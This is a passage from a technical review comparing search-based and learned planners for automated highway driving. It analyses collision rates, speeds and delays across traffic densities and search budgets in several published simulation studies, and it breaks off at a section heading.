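| Iterations | Plain, 5,400 | Nudging, 5,400 | Guided, 5,400 | Plain, 9,400 | Nudging, 9,400 | Guided, 9,400 | Nudging, 12,000 | Guided, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92.8 | 90 | 113.8 | 125.2 | 112.4 | 120.8 | 384.8 | 400.8 |
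| 50 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 72 | 11 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 7 | 2.6 | 0 | 55 | 4.6 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 500 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 25.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network alone had 22, 35 and 61 collisions at the three flows.

With 500 or more iterations, MCTS with nudging had no collisions at any flow in five simulated hours per setting. With the network's guidance, 100 iterations were enough to avoid collisions at the lowest flow and 200 at the other two. Peridis reports this as a saving of 400 iterations at the lowest flow and 300 at the others.

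Those figures are approximate because the researchers tested only seven iteration budgets. At the lowest flow, the guided search reached zero between 50 and 100 iterations and the unguided search between 200 and 500, so the guided search could have needed anywhere from about 100 to 450 fewer iterations. At the higher flows, the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 400. Each guided iteration also took longer to compute, so fewer iterations did not mean a faster decision.

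In very short searches of 30 and 50 iterations, guidance from the network made results slightly worse. Peridis and colleagues attribute this to the network's training data, which came from searches with 1,000 iterations, so its guidance suits long searches. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at the lowest flow the network alone had 22 collisions, while the guided search with 30 iterations had 113.8. Evidently the short search used the guidance poorly.

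Too few samples may be the main problem. Thirty iterations spread evenly over 15 actions would give each action two random rollouts. The network's bonus concentrates rollouts on a few actions, which leaves even fewer for the rest. The planner takes the action with the highest score, so it can choose one because of a single lucky rollout. The network alone had fewer collisions at every flow than any search with up to 50 iterations, although the difference from MCTS with nudging at the highest flow was small (61 versus 63.6). With only five seeds, some of these differences may be due to chance.

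Without search, the network had at least 22 collisions an hour, although it learned from a planner that had none. It matched the search's choice in 72 per cent of the recorded situations. Much of the disagreement comes from the search's random rollouts, which can lead to different choices in the same situation. When the researchers removed this randomness by cutting the rollouts to a single step, a network trained on the new data matched the search's choice 95.8 per cent of the time. The original network's probabilities were also close to the rate at which the search made the same choice. Where the network gave its preferred action a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, the search had chosen that action 59 per cent of the time.

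Such averages are a poor measure of safety. At the lowest flow, a car spends about 17.6 seconds on the road and makes 70 decisions, so 5,400 cars make about 380,000 decisions in an hour. With 22 collisions, that is one per 17,000 decisions. Errors this rare hardly change an agreement score, and the network runs without a search that could correct them.

At 9,400 cars per hour, plain MCTS had 25.8 collisions even with 1,000 iterations, while the version with nudging had none with 500. Plain MCTS detects only cars whose position is ahead of its own, so it misses a car alongside that is one metre further back and can steer into it however long it searches.

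The comparison therefore mixes the effect of giving way to faster cars with the effect of seeing the cars alongside. Testing a planner that saw the cars beside it but ignored those further back would separate the two effects. Peridis also mentions parameter tuning as part of the improvement over the older plain version, which a fellow student developed in 2023.

Plain MCTS has no figures at 12,000 cars per hour because, according to Peridis, all its cars collided at the front of the road and the simulation could not continue. This outcome is worse than any in the table, so averaging each planner's results over the available flows would make plain MCTS look better than it was.

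It is also puzzling, because Peridis writes that cars continue after a collision without slowing the traffic. Perhaps the overlapping cars near the entrance left no room for new ones.

At the lowest flow, plain MCTS has the same result at 500, 750 and 1,000 iterations: an average of 3.8 collisions with a standard deviation of 0.84. The only five whole numbers that give these values are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so the same set must have come up three times, even though changing the number of iterations changes the random draws in every search. At 9,400 cars per hour, the averages for the same three iteration counts were 48.6, 35.2 and 25.8 collisions.

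Peridis takes the repetition to mean that the planner had reached its best performance. That could be right if no amount of search could have prevented these collisions. The repetition could also be a copying error, and the counts for the individual runs would show which explanation is correct.

The network's three collision figures are also averages over five seeds, but all three are whole numbers. An average of five counts is a whole number only about one time in five, so the researchers probably rounded the figures. They give no standard deviations for them.

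### Collisions per kilometre

If every demanded car gets in, a run contains 2,700 vehicle-kilometres at the lowest flow, 4,700 at the middle one and 6,000 at the highest. Dividing the counts by these distances gives the collisions per 1,000 vehicle-kilometres:

| Planner | 5,400 cars per hour | 9,400 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| Plain, 1,000 iterations | 1.4 | 5.5 | no result |
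| Nudging, 30 iterations | 33.3 | 23.9 | 64.1 |
| Nudging, 50 iterations | 10.1 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| Nudging, 100 iterations | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Nudging, 200 iterations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Guided, 30 iterations | 42.1 | 25.7 | 66.8 |
| Guided, 50 iterations | 11.0 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Guided, 100 iterations | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The network's collisions rise by a factor of 2.8, from 22 at the lowest flow to 61 at the highest. Most of this increase comes from more driving, since the distance driven rises by a factor of 2.2 and the number of collisions per unit of distance by a factor of only 1.25. Between the two lower flows, this rate falls slightly.

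MCTS with nudging shows the same pattern at 50 and 100 iterations. With 100 iterations, its count more than doubles, from 7.6 at the lowest flow to 16.8 at the highest, but the rate is 2.8 at both. This is surprising because cars in dense traffic meet more neighbours per kilometre. It suggests that the planner handled each encounter better or that the encounters were milder.

For plain MCTS with 1,000 iterations, by contrast, the rate rises about fourfold between the two lower flows, from 1.4 to 5.5, so denser traffic is more dangerous here. A blind spot to the rear would produce such a rise, because cars are in the blind spot more often in denser traffic. If the repeated 3.8 is an error, however, the size of the increase is also uncertain.

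With only 30 iterations, both searches that use information about traffic behind the car have their lowest rate at the middle flow and by far their highest at 12,000 cars per hour. The number of iterations needed for tolerable driving evidently grows with traffic, so a comparison at a single number of iterations could show almost any relation between density and risk.

These rates all assume that every car in the demanded flow entered the highway. Peridis mentions longer waits before entry among the effects of dense traffic, so the distances driven at the higher flows may be smaller than assumed. If only 10,000 of the 12,000 cars entered, the network's rate at the highest flow would be 12.2 instead of 10.2.

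None of the four planners follows fixed rules, so the test does not show whether search or learning is needed to avoid collisions on such a road. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that their rule-based cars had no collisions in the runs they present, although they had to limit acceleration to prevent a few. The ring road, mix of car sizes and starting positions differed from those in the later test, so the results are not directly comparable. Running the rule-based cars on the same 500 metres of road as the four planners would provide the missing baseline.

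### Speed and delay

The planners differ far less in speed than in collisions. These are the averages at 1,000 iterations, except for the network alone, which does not search:

| | 5,400 cars per hour | 9,400 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided: speed (m/s) | 28.75 | 28.00 | 27.50 |
| Nudging: speed (m/s) | 28.67 | 27.92 | 27.41 |
| Plain: speed (m/s) | 28.40 | 26.94 | no result |
| Network alone: speed (m/s) | 28.42 | 27.61 | 26.98 |
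| Guided: delay | 0.58 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Nudging: delay | 0.61 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Plain: delay | 0.64 | 1.67 | no result |
| Network alone: delay | 0.73 | 1.35 | 1.69 |

Peridis and colleagues label the delays as milliseconds, but the speeds show that they must be seconds. At 28.75 m/s, a car takes 500 / 28.75 = 17.39 seconds to drive the 500-metre road. If the desired speeds are spread evenly between 25 and 35 m/s, the average unhindered travel time is 16.82 seconds. The difference is 0.57 seconds, almost exactly the 0.58 in the table. In 0.58 milliseconds, a car would travel less than two centimetres. Peridis uses the same wrong label in his table but writes "seconds" when discussing it.

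As traffic increases, delay changes by a much larger percentage than speed. Between the two lower flows, the guided search's speed falls by 2.6 per cent while its delay rises by 93 per cent. Both figures describe the same slowdown, but delay is a small difference between two travel times of about 17 seconds, so a modest change in travel time can nearly double it.

Part of the delay comes from the entry speed of 25 m/s, not from traffic. Averaged over all desired speeds, reaching the desired speed adds about 0.26 seconds of delay at an acceleration of 2 m/s² and 0.10 seconds at 5 m/s². These losses are between a fifth and almost half of the guided search's delay at the lowest flow.

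Network guidance raises the average speed by less than 0.1 m/s and saves at most 0.05 seconds over the 500 metres. The largest gap between two searches is at 9,400 cars per hour, where plain MCTS is 1 m/s slower than MCTS with nudging and loses half a second more. So cars that make way for faster ones behind them seem to help the traffic as a whole, though the blind spot may also explain some of this difference.

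The planners sometimes rank differently by average speed than by average delay. At the lowest flow, the network alone is slightly faster than plain MCTS but has a longer delay, 0.73 seconds against 0.64. This can happen when speeds vary more from car to car, because a car going slower than average loses more time than a car going faster by the same amount gains.

With 30 and 50 iterations, all the searches produced slightly faster driving and less delay than they did with more iterations. Peridis and colleagues attribute this to reckless decisions, and the collision counts support that explanation. Cars that collide in the simulation continue on their way without holding anyone up, so a planner can have hundreds of collisions an hour without losing any speed.

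## What do other studies find as traffic gets denser?

Planners do worse on ordinary lanes than on the lane-free road of Peridis and colleagues. Most fail far more often as density rises, even when trained at the test density.

### How dense is "dense"?

Much of the evidence comes from highway-env, a simulator with a "density" setting that controls how closely it places the other cars at the start of an episode. Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DiLu*, introduced three combinations of lane count and density to test a planner built on a large language model: four lanes at density 2, five lanes at 2.5 and five lanes at 3. Several studies reuse these combinations, including *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which tested other planners. Fors, Olofsson and Frisk (2021), in *Resilient Branching MPC for Multi-Vehicle Traffic Scenarios Using Adversarial Disturbance Sequences*, used four lanes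 at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the default density. *LA-RL* describes the densities in its main test only as low, medium and high.

The papers don't report enough to convert any of these settings to cars per kilometre. Wen and colleagues show screenshots of theirs and note that higher settings bring more cars, shorter gaps and lower speeds. Measuring the average spacing between cars during the runs would have allowed the conversion.

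Other researchers set the number of cars. Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker (2022), in *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, placed between 10 and 80 cars on a three-lane road but did not state its length. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, placed 10 to 14 cars on a 150-metre lane, or 67 to 93 cars per kilometre.

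Yan and colleagues set the spacing instead. Their six levels, A to F, run from a "headway" of 20 to 30 metres down to 5 to 10 metres. Headway here presumably means the gap between cars, because if it were measured from front bumper to front bumper, cars five metres long would touch at the low end of level F. The densities in the table are based on a spacing of one car length plus the midpoint of each range.

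| Study | Lanes | How the traffic level is set | Levels | Cars per km per lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peridis and colleagues | none (10.2 m wide) | cars per hour | 5,400; 9,400; 12,000 | 17; 31; 40 per third of the width |
| Bouton and colleagues | 1, plus a ramp | number of cars on 150 m | 10–14 | 67–93 |
| Yan and colleagues | 2 | gap between cars | A to F | about 33; 40; 50; 59; 71; 80 |
| Mirchevska and colleagues | 3 | number of cars | 10, 20, … 80 | no road length given |
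| Fors and colleagues | 4 | highway-env setting | 1, 1.5 and 2 × default | no spacing given |
| Wen and colleagues, Ye and colleagues | 4 or 5 | highway-env setting | 2; 2.5; 3 | no spacing given |
| *LA-RL*, main test | 3 | highway-env setting | low, medium, high | no numbers given |

An ordinary highway reaches capacity at about 28 cars per kilometre of lane, and the merging test has roughly two to three times that density. Its cars move at about 5 m/s, so each lane carries only 1,200 to 1,700 cars per hour. A free-flowing lane carries as many with 10 to 15 cars per kilometre.

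In the test by Yan and colleagues, the other cars start at 5 to 6 m/s and the tested car can't exceed 10 m/s. With its maximum braking of 6 m/s², the tested car can stop from 10 m/s within 8.3 metres, but it would need 75 metres from 30 m/s. Level F therefore tests a planner in a slow jam, while "high density" in highway-env can mean cars moving at around 20 m/s with very little room between them.

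Traffic may also not stay at its starting density. At level F every gap is at most 10 metres, but Yan and colleagues give their "normal" drivers a desired gap of 10 metres and their "cautious" drivers one of 15. Most of these drivers therefore start closer to the next car than their desired gap and have to drop back, which thins out the traffic if there is room behind.

### Planners tested at the density they trained for

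The main test in *LA-RL* used 100 one-minute episodes at each traffic density. For this test, the researchers trained every learned planner separately for each density, so none was tested in denser traffic than it had trained in.

LA-RL's small language model reads a description of the surrounding traffic and chooses whether to move left, move right or stay in lane. An optimiser then works out the steering and acceleration, subject to minimum distances from other cars. If no course keeps these distances, a "slack" term lets the optimiser break them slightly, for a penalty, so that it still finds a solution.

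PPO and DQN are standard reinforcement learning methods. The label in brackets gives the type of network. An MLP is a plain network, an attention network learns which other cars matter most, and a CNN is designed for images. SO-DM and DRB-FSM are older planning systems without a slack term. Each cell gives the results at low, medium and high density.

| Planner | Episodes finished (%) | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) | Lane changes per episode |
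|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100 / 98 / 84 | 22.4 / 19.2 / 17.8 | 1,322 / 1,113 / 956 | 3.9 / 3.8 / 2.7 |
| PPO (attention) | 94 / 22 / 2 | 20.0 / 9.6 / 9.1 | 1,150 / 200 / 39 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
| DQN (MLP) | 67 / 24 / 7 | 22.2 / 20.1 / 19.5 | 1,037 / 439 / 165 | 1.8 / 3.7 / 0.9 |
| PPO (MLP) | 60 / 12 / 5 | 21.6 / 20.1 / 19.1 | 929 / 283 / 110 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.0 |
| SO-DM | 32 / 3 / 0 | 24.2 / 23.8 / 24.2 | 584 / 119 / 43 | 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
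| DRB-FSM | 29 / 10 / 2 | 24.1 / 23.6 / 24.3 | 548 / 205 / 60 | 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| DQN (CNN) | 4 / 0 / 0 | 26.1 / 21.1 / 19.8 | 558 / 124 / 54 | 2.6 / 1.3 / 0.8 |

At low density, PPO (attention) looks nearly as good as LA-RL. At high density, it finishes 2 episodes in 100 while LA-RL finishes 84, a difference that a test in light traffic alone would have almost entirely missed.

The table doesn't show which part of LA-RL is responsible for its better results. The DQN and PPO planners are standard learners without an optimiser that enforces distances, so they differ from LA-RL in the language model, the safety layer and the reward. The length of training may also matter. The researchers also tested two altered versions of LA-RL that kept the language model and the safety layer, one with highway-env's own reward and one with a lower penalty for breaking the minimum distances. On four lanes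 at density 2, the lower penalty raised the average speed from 20.6 to 21.7 m/s and cut the share of finished episodes from 97.5 to 90 per cent. The safety layer evidently matters, but finding out whether the language model does would require testing a version without it.

Four years earlier, Fors and colleagues found a similar decline in a comparison closer to one between search and learning. They tested model predictive control (MPC), which computes the best course for the next few seconds (three in this study), carries out the first step, and then starts again. Like tree search, MPC looks ahead before every decision, but it refines one continuous course instead of sampling many sequences of actions.

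The researchers' "nominal" version assumes that other cars keep their speed. The "branching" version also plans an escape in case a nearby car speeds up, brakes or drifts towards it, covering the two most dangerous of these moves. They compared these versions with TQC, the best of four learned planners they had tried. They trained TQC for five million steps at the default traffic density, then one million at 1.5 times that density and one million at twice the default. Each planner drove 100 episodes of 20 seconds at each density.

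| Density | Episodes without a collision: learner / nominal / branching | Share of the maximum reward: learner / nominal / branching |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 / 98 / 100 | 99% / 95% / 93% |
| 1.5 × default | 90 / 90 / 99 | 93% / 89% / 89% |
| 2 × default | 63 / 66 / 85 | 76% / 70% / 77% |

The share of runs without a collision fell from 100 to 63 per cent for the learner as traffic got denser, although the learner had trained at each density. It had the highest reward in the lightest traffic, but in the densest it was one percentage point behind the branching planner. That small gap is a poor guide to safety, because the learner had 37 collisions and the branching planner had 15. The reward obscures this difference because it also depends on speed and keeping right. A car that survives in the rightmost lane at 20 m/s already gets 73 per cent of the maximum reward at every step. The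 MPC planners also did not optimise this reward.

The nominal planner matters most for comparing planning with learning. It looked ahead at every decision but collided about as often as the learner at all three densities. The improvement came from preparing for other cars to do something unexpected. Fors and colleagues had also adjusted the branching planner to the highway test, assuming milder disturbances so that it would still overtake in dense traffic. The branching planner and the learner had therefore both had some preparation for the test.

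### Fast planners that crash and safe planners that hang back

DQN (CNN) has the highest speed in *LA-RL*'s low-density test, but much of that is due to survivor bias. The researchers describe the planner as keeping a high speed until it hits the car in front or crashes during an aggressive lane change.

PPO (attention) fails in a less obvious way. At low density it finishes 94 per cent of its episodes at 20 m/s with almost no lane changes. The researchers call this passive car-following, but the car probably cruised at a constant speed while faster traffic drew away. Its longest episode covers 1,180.51 metres at both low and high density. A car that follows others matches their speeds, which vary between episodes, so the identical distances suggest that no other car influenced it in either episode.

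At medium density, some of the planner's successful episodes must have been much slower still. It covered 19,985 metres in total over 100 episodes, 22 of which lasted the full minute. At 1,180 metres each, those 22 alone would have totalled about 26,000 metres. A planner that drives very slowly for 60 seconds without being hit gets the same success score as one that keeps up with traffic.

Ye and colleagues deliberately demonstrate the same effect. One of their planners, a cautious one, earned a constant reward for every moment it survived and nothing for speed. On four lanes at density 2, where it had trained, it finished all 17 episodes and covered 610 metres per episode. GRAD, a learned planner with an additional reward for speed, finished 16 but covered 930 metres per episode. In unfamiliar traffic, on five lanes at density 3, the cautious planner's slow driving no longer looked safer.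 It finished 9 episodes to GRAD's 10 and failed nearly twice as often per kilometre (1.1 times against 0.6).

Frequent lane changes are also a poor sign of skill. *LA-RL* presents its planner's frequent changes as wise decisions that gain space and speed, and the distances in the three-lane test support this. In its second test, which used Wen and colleagues' settings, LA-RL changed lanes 3.3 times in 30 seconds on four lanes at density 2 and 9.2 times on five lanes at density 2.5. Its average speed was 20.6 m/s in both, so the additional changes look more like indecision.

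A learned planner's caution can depend on its training examples. Mirchevska and colleagues trained their planner offline, on about 500,000 recorded situations in which the car had acted at random. When they left out all examples that ended in a crash or off the road, the planner never learned to avoid collisions and lasted only five seconds in a test with 50 other cars. With too many such examples it drove slowly, and it did best when they made up about 30 per cent of the training data.

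They then compared this planner with four others in 80 scenarios, ten for each number of cars. It had the highest average speed at every traffic level and caused no collisions. The comparison was based on speed, so it gives little evidence of which of the other four drove safely. Speeds dipped at 50 cars because the random placement of cars created a traffic jam in a few of those scenarios. With ten scenarios per level, a few unlucky placements can make a lower density harder than a higher one.

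### When waiting is a failure

Merging tests expose caution better because a car that waits forever fails the test. In the test by Bouton and colleagues, a car on a ramp has to join a lane where some gaps are shorter than two metres, so it can often merge only if another driver makes room. Each simulated driver has a cooperation level between 0 (ignores the merging car) and 1 (yields whenever that car will reach the merge point first). An attempt counts as a time-out if the car has not completed the merge after 50 seconds.

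When the researchers trained a network directly in this traffic, it learned to stay on the ramp, which avoided every collision but never completed a merge. They solved the problem by starting with 5 to 12 cars on the main lane and adding more later. The problem came from training at the test density from the start, which is the obvious fix for a planner that fails in denser traffic.

Each finished planner then drove 1,000 simulations with 10 to 14 cars. Tree search with an exact model of the other drivers, including each one's cooperation level, had no collisions. But it often timed out, and the researchers suspect that the limit of half a second per decision was too short. The learned planners timed out much less often. A network given only positions and speeds collided in 2 per cent of the simulations. A version that was also given a running estimate of each driver's cooperation level collided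 in about 0.6 per cent, as low a rate as that of a network given the true levels.

The search did far worse without perfect information about the other drivers. Bouton and colleagues ran it with three fixed assumptions about them, and all three versions had collisions in well over 1 per cent of the simulations. Assuming that every driver cooperates gave the fastest merges of any planner, while assuming that none does gave the slowest merges and the most time-outs. The search was the safest planner in the test when it had perfect information, but it was less safe than the plain network when it had only the information a real car has.

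Yan and colleagues report task success separately for ramps. On the exit ramp, one of their baselines avoided collisions in 97.8 per cent of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1 per cent. This baseline switches to the IDM, which only follows the car ahead, whenever the learner's choice looks unsafe. Their own system had no collisions and took the exit in 80.2 per cent of episodes.

In their merging figures, an episode can count as a success even if it includes a collision. The same baseline merged successfully in 89.3 per cent of episodes but avoided collisions in only 48.2 per cent, so at least 41 per cent of its episodes must have counted as both a success and a collision.

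### Denser traffic than in training

Wen and colleagues trained GRAD on four lanes at density 2 and then tested it in denser traffic without retraining. *LA-RL* and Ye and colleagues did the same with their planners. Episodes last 30 seconds, and the figures are the percentage of episodes finished. Hybrid-Driving combines a language model with a knowledge graph and driving rules.

| Planner | Reported by | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
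|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | *LA-RL* | 97.5 | 92.5 | 80 |
| Hybrid-Driving | *LA-RL* | 80 | 72.5 | 45 |
| DiLu | Wen and colleagues | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| GRAD | Wen and colleagues | 69 | – | about 10 |
| GRAD | Ye and colleagues | 94 | 88 | 59 |
| Reward for survival only | Ye and colleagues | 100 | 88 | 53 |
| LORD, from text | Ye and colleagues | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| LORD, from video | Ye and colleagues | 100 | 88 | 82 |

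Every planner does worse at density 3. Wen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit, or adapt too closely to the traffic it trained in. That is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't prove it. Denser traffic is harder for any planner, and the results of the retrained planners in the main test of *LA-RL* and in the test by Fors and colleagues fell just as steeply. The number of lanes also changes between the first two settings. Isolating overfitting would require training a second copy of each planner at density 3 and comparing the two copies there, which none of these three studies does.

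Ye and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects. In their method, LORD, a pretrained model compares the current traffic with a short text, and the planner's reward in training depends on the similarity. One version rewards the planner for situations unlike a text describing a collision, and another rewards it for situations similar to a text describing safe driving. When the pretrained model used written descriptions of the traffic, both planners finished every episode at the training density. On five lanes at density 3, the planner trained with the collision text finished 10 of 17 episodes and the other finished 4. Both faced the same increase in difficulty, so the difference must come from what they had learned, though chance may explain part of it because each episode counts for about six percentage points.

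Yan and colleagues trained at level C and tested at all six levels. The safety of a plain DQN fell the most as traffic became denser, while their own system stayed close to 100 per cent collision-free at every level. That system rejects any action that would break a calculated safe distance. This rule depends on physics and not on the traffic seen in training, which may be why it also works well at other densities.

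### Crashes in the first two seconds

*LA-RL* also gives the average driving time in its second test, which shows roughly when the failures happened. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which fits 40 episodes per setting. On five lanes at density 3, 32 episodes lasted the full 30 seconds and 8 ended early, and the average over all 40 was 24.38 seconds. The total is therefore about 975 seconds, of which the 32 complete episodes account for 960. That leaves about 15 seconds for the eight failures, or just under two seconds each on average.

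The same calculation gives 1.7 seconds at density 2.5 and about three seconds for the single failure at density 2. A planner that got through the first few seconds almost always finished the episode. In the three-lane test, SO-DM did not finish any episodes at high density and covered 43 metres on average, which takes 1.8 seconds at its speed.

Failures this early have more to do with where the simulator puts the cars than with driving in dense traffic. In one situation in the paper, the tested car is travelling at 25 m/s and the car 8.4 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 23.1 m/s. If the positions mark the middle of each car and both are five metres long, the gap is 3.4 metres and closes in 1.8 seconds. DiLu decides once per second, so it has one or two decisions in which to prevent the crash. Human drivers rarely get this close at that speed, and a good planner would not have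 done so.

Bouton and colleagues avoided this problem by running the traffic for 10 to 20 seconds before the tested car appeared, so that the other drivers could adjust their gaps. Without such a warm-up, a higher density setting mainly produces more bad starting positions. Skipping the warm-up also makes success rates harder to convert between episode lengths. If risk were constant, an 80 per cent success rate over 30 seconds would mean 64 per cent over a minute, but when nearly all failures come at the start, the rate over a minute stays close to 80 per cent.

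### The same planner with different scores

GRAD finished about 10 per cent of episodes at density 3 in the test by Wen and colleagues and 59 per cent in the test by Ye and colleagues. Both tests used the same number of lanes and the same density setting, but the two groups trained GRAD differently. Wen and colleagues rewarded speeds between 10 and 32, while Ye and colleagues rewarded speeds between 20 and 40, so the version trained to drive faster was also much safer.

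*LA-RL* uses the 10 per cent figure for GRAD and reports a lead of 70 percentage points. With Ye and colleagues' figure, the lead would be 21 points, and LORD trained from video would be level with LA-RL. The study also lists an average driving time of 16 seconds for DiLu at density 2.5. If DiLu had finished 65 per cent of its 30-second episodes, as in the table, those episodes alone would bring the average to 19.5 seconds, so the two figures must come from different runs.

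Results can differ even more between studies. If the default density in highway-env is 1, then Fors and colleagues' densest traffic is the same setting as Wen and colleagues' easiest, four lanes at density 2. A learned planner trained for that traffic collided in 37 of 100 episodes of 20 seconds. The planner that Ye and colleagues rewarded only for surviving had no collisions in 17 episodes of 30 seconds. But the planner with 37 collisions had a target speed of up to 30 m/s, while Ye and colleagues' drove at about 20 m/s, so the difference in collisions should not be read as progress between 2021 and 2024.

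The behaviour of the other cars can also change how planners rank, even at the same density. Yan and colleagues mix three driving styles, and their aggressive drivers keep a gap of only five metres and exceed the speed limit by 30 per cent. The mix is the same at every density level from A to F, so those results do not show what style contributes. A separate test does, by letting cars in the next lane force their way in when the tested car comes near. Aggressive drivers do so with a probability of one in nine, and cautious drivers with a probability of one in 27.

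| Planner (two lanes) | Collision-free, ordinary traffic (%) | Collision-free, with forced cut-ins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system of Yan and colleagues | 100 | 92.9 |
| Safety check with their rules for lane positions | 100 | 87.5 |
| Simple safety check | 100 | 38.0 |
| Learner with a penalty for unsafe actions | 96.9 | 37.9 |
| Learner with takeover by the IDM | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| Plain DQN | 8.6 | 5.0 |

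In ordinary traffic, the simple safety check does as well as the full system and 11 points better than the planner that hands over to the IDM. With forced cut-ins, it does worse than that planner. A study that varied only density would have ranked the simple check higher.

There is less evidence comparing search-based and learned planners than the number of studies suggests. Bouton and colleagues compare tree search with learned planners, but only on a ramp and at one range of densities. Fors and colleagues vary the density, but they compare planners that optimise a single course with only one type of learner. In their results, the planner that looked ahead without allowing for surprises lost as much safety in dense traffic as the learner did. These studies therefore give no good reason to believe that, on ordinary lanes, rising density hurts learned planners more than search-based ones.

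## How much search does a planner need, and how can unequal computing costs be compared?

Changing only the search budget can make a search-based planner good or bad. In the lane-free test by Peridis and colleagues, with 30 iterations per decision, MCTS with nudging collided several times as often as the network alone. With 500, it had no collisions. Testing at only one of these budgets would have shown a clear win for either learning or search, depending on the budget chosen.

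### Where the curve levels off

Researchers can test several search budgets and plot performance against the number of iterations. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. The random error in an action's average result shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so halving the error takes four times as many. A few dozen iterations may be enough to distinguish braking from an action that leads to a crash, but distinguishing two nearly equal actions can take thousands.

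*A Value Based Parallel Update MCTS Method for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision Making* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a search that steers two automated cars among four simulated human drivers, varying the number of rollouts per decision. The score rose markedly between 70 and about 200 rollouts. Beyond that it improved only marginally, while computation kept growing in proportion to the number of rollouts.

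The curve had this shape only when the exploration constant, which sets how often the search returns to rarely tried actions, was well tuned. Values between 17 and 22 worked best, and at 10 or below the search settled on mediocre actions too early. So a flat curve can mean that more search would not help, or that a badly chosen constant is limiting the search.

Too few runs can also make performance look unaffected by the search budget. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) applies tree search to routing a mobile charger. Cutting the search budget to a sixteenth reduced the time per decision from about 42 seconds to under three, with no statistically detectable loss in performance. However, with a sample of only ten, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

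The levelling-off point also depends on the metric. In the lane-free test, the average speed of MCTS with nudging was still rising slowly at 1,000 iterations, long after its collisions had reached zero. Collisions cannot fall below zero, so their curve flattens even if the planner keeps improving. The guided search also needed more iterations to avoid collisions in heavier traffic, with 100 at the lowest flow and 200 at the higher ones.

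Search can also make individual decisions worse. *DriveTTO* (2026) uses search to improve the paths that learned driving planners propose. Of 198 proposals that scored zero, the search raised about 102 above zero per run on average, but it also reduced 41 acceptable proposals to zero. The share of zero scores fell from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent. An average score would show this improvement without revealing the new failures.

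### A truck that has to reach its exit

Hoel and colleagues published an early example of a full curve. Their planners drove a 12-metre truck on a simulated four-lane highway with about 20 cars. In one task, the truck had to stay close to 25 m/s for 150 seconds with few lane changes. In the other, it started in the leftmost lane and had to reach the rightmost lane within 1,000 metres to take an exit. Within each task, every planner faced the same 100 episodes.

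| Planner in the exit task | Iterations per decision | Exits reached |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: IDM, moving right whenever safe | none | 54% |
| Trained network alone | 1 | 14% |
| Network-guided MCTS | 10 | 70% |
| Plain MCTS | 2,000 | 70% |
| Network-guided MCTS | 2,000 | 100% |

With a single iteration, the planner returns the network's preferred action, so that row shows the learned planner without search. It did far worse than the rule-based planner. With ten iterations, it performed as well as a plain search that used 2,000.

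In continuous driving, the network alone already drove faster than the IDM with MOBIL. The guided search began to outperform plain MCTS at about 30 iterations, and its performance levelled off at about 1,000. Hoel and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the consequences of a mistake, since a poor choice in continuous driving loses a little time but one near the exit can make the vehicle miss it.

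Plain MCTS was at a disadvantage in the exit task. Its rollouts covered 15 seconds, or 375 metres at 25 m/s, so in the first half of the approach they usually ended before the exit. The simulated driver in the rollouts also followed the IDM and MOBIL, which do not take exits into account. The search therefore had to find most of the lane changes itself, and extra iterations would have improved its results only slowly. The guided search avoided these problems because it used the network's value estimates instead of rollouts.

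These results don't show how much search a planner needs to avoid crashes, because the program removed every action that would lead to a collision before each decision. The test therefore measured only efficiency and whether the truck reached its exit. The search also used the same driver formulas as the simulator, which probably made it more efficient than it would be on a real road.

### What an iteration costs

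Equal numbers of iterations can involve very different amounts of computing. In the test by Hoel and colleagues, a guided iteration replaced up to 20 rollout steps with one run of the network, so it could have taken less computing time than a plain one if the network was fast. In the lane-free test, the guided search kept the rollout, so its iterations always took more computing time than plain ones.

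Planners can also get different amounts of information from each iteration. When a rollout ends badly, Han and colleagues' search lowers the scores of similar actions as well, which more than doubled the average search depth with the same 200 rollouts. Their program keeps the useful part of the tree for the next decision, so each decision draws on more than 200 rollouts, whereas Peridis and colleagues build a new tree for each decision.

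How much computing time search adds to a learned planner depends on what the planner already computes. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured this on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The search itself took between 1.9 and 20.4 milliseconds, depending on its size, but it needed a network to score the candidate paths. A separate scoring network took about 100 milliseconds to process the scene. If the planner already contained such a network, search added little computing time.

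*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for tree search. A network reduces the number of iterations needed, but running it in every iteration can cancel the gain. Its planner, built at the self-driving company Motional, runs a simple tree search without a policy network to produce candidate paths, and a learned scoring function then picks the most human-like one. This made the search small enough to run on the computer in a real car.

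### The lane-free comparison at equal time

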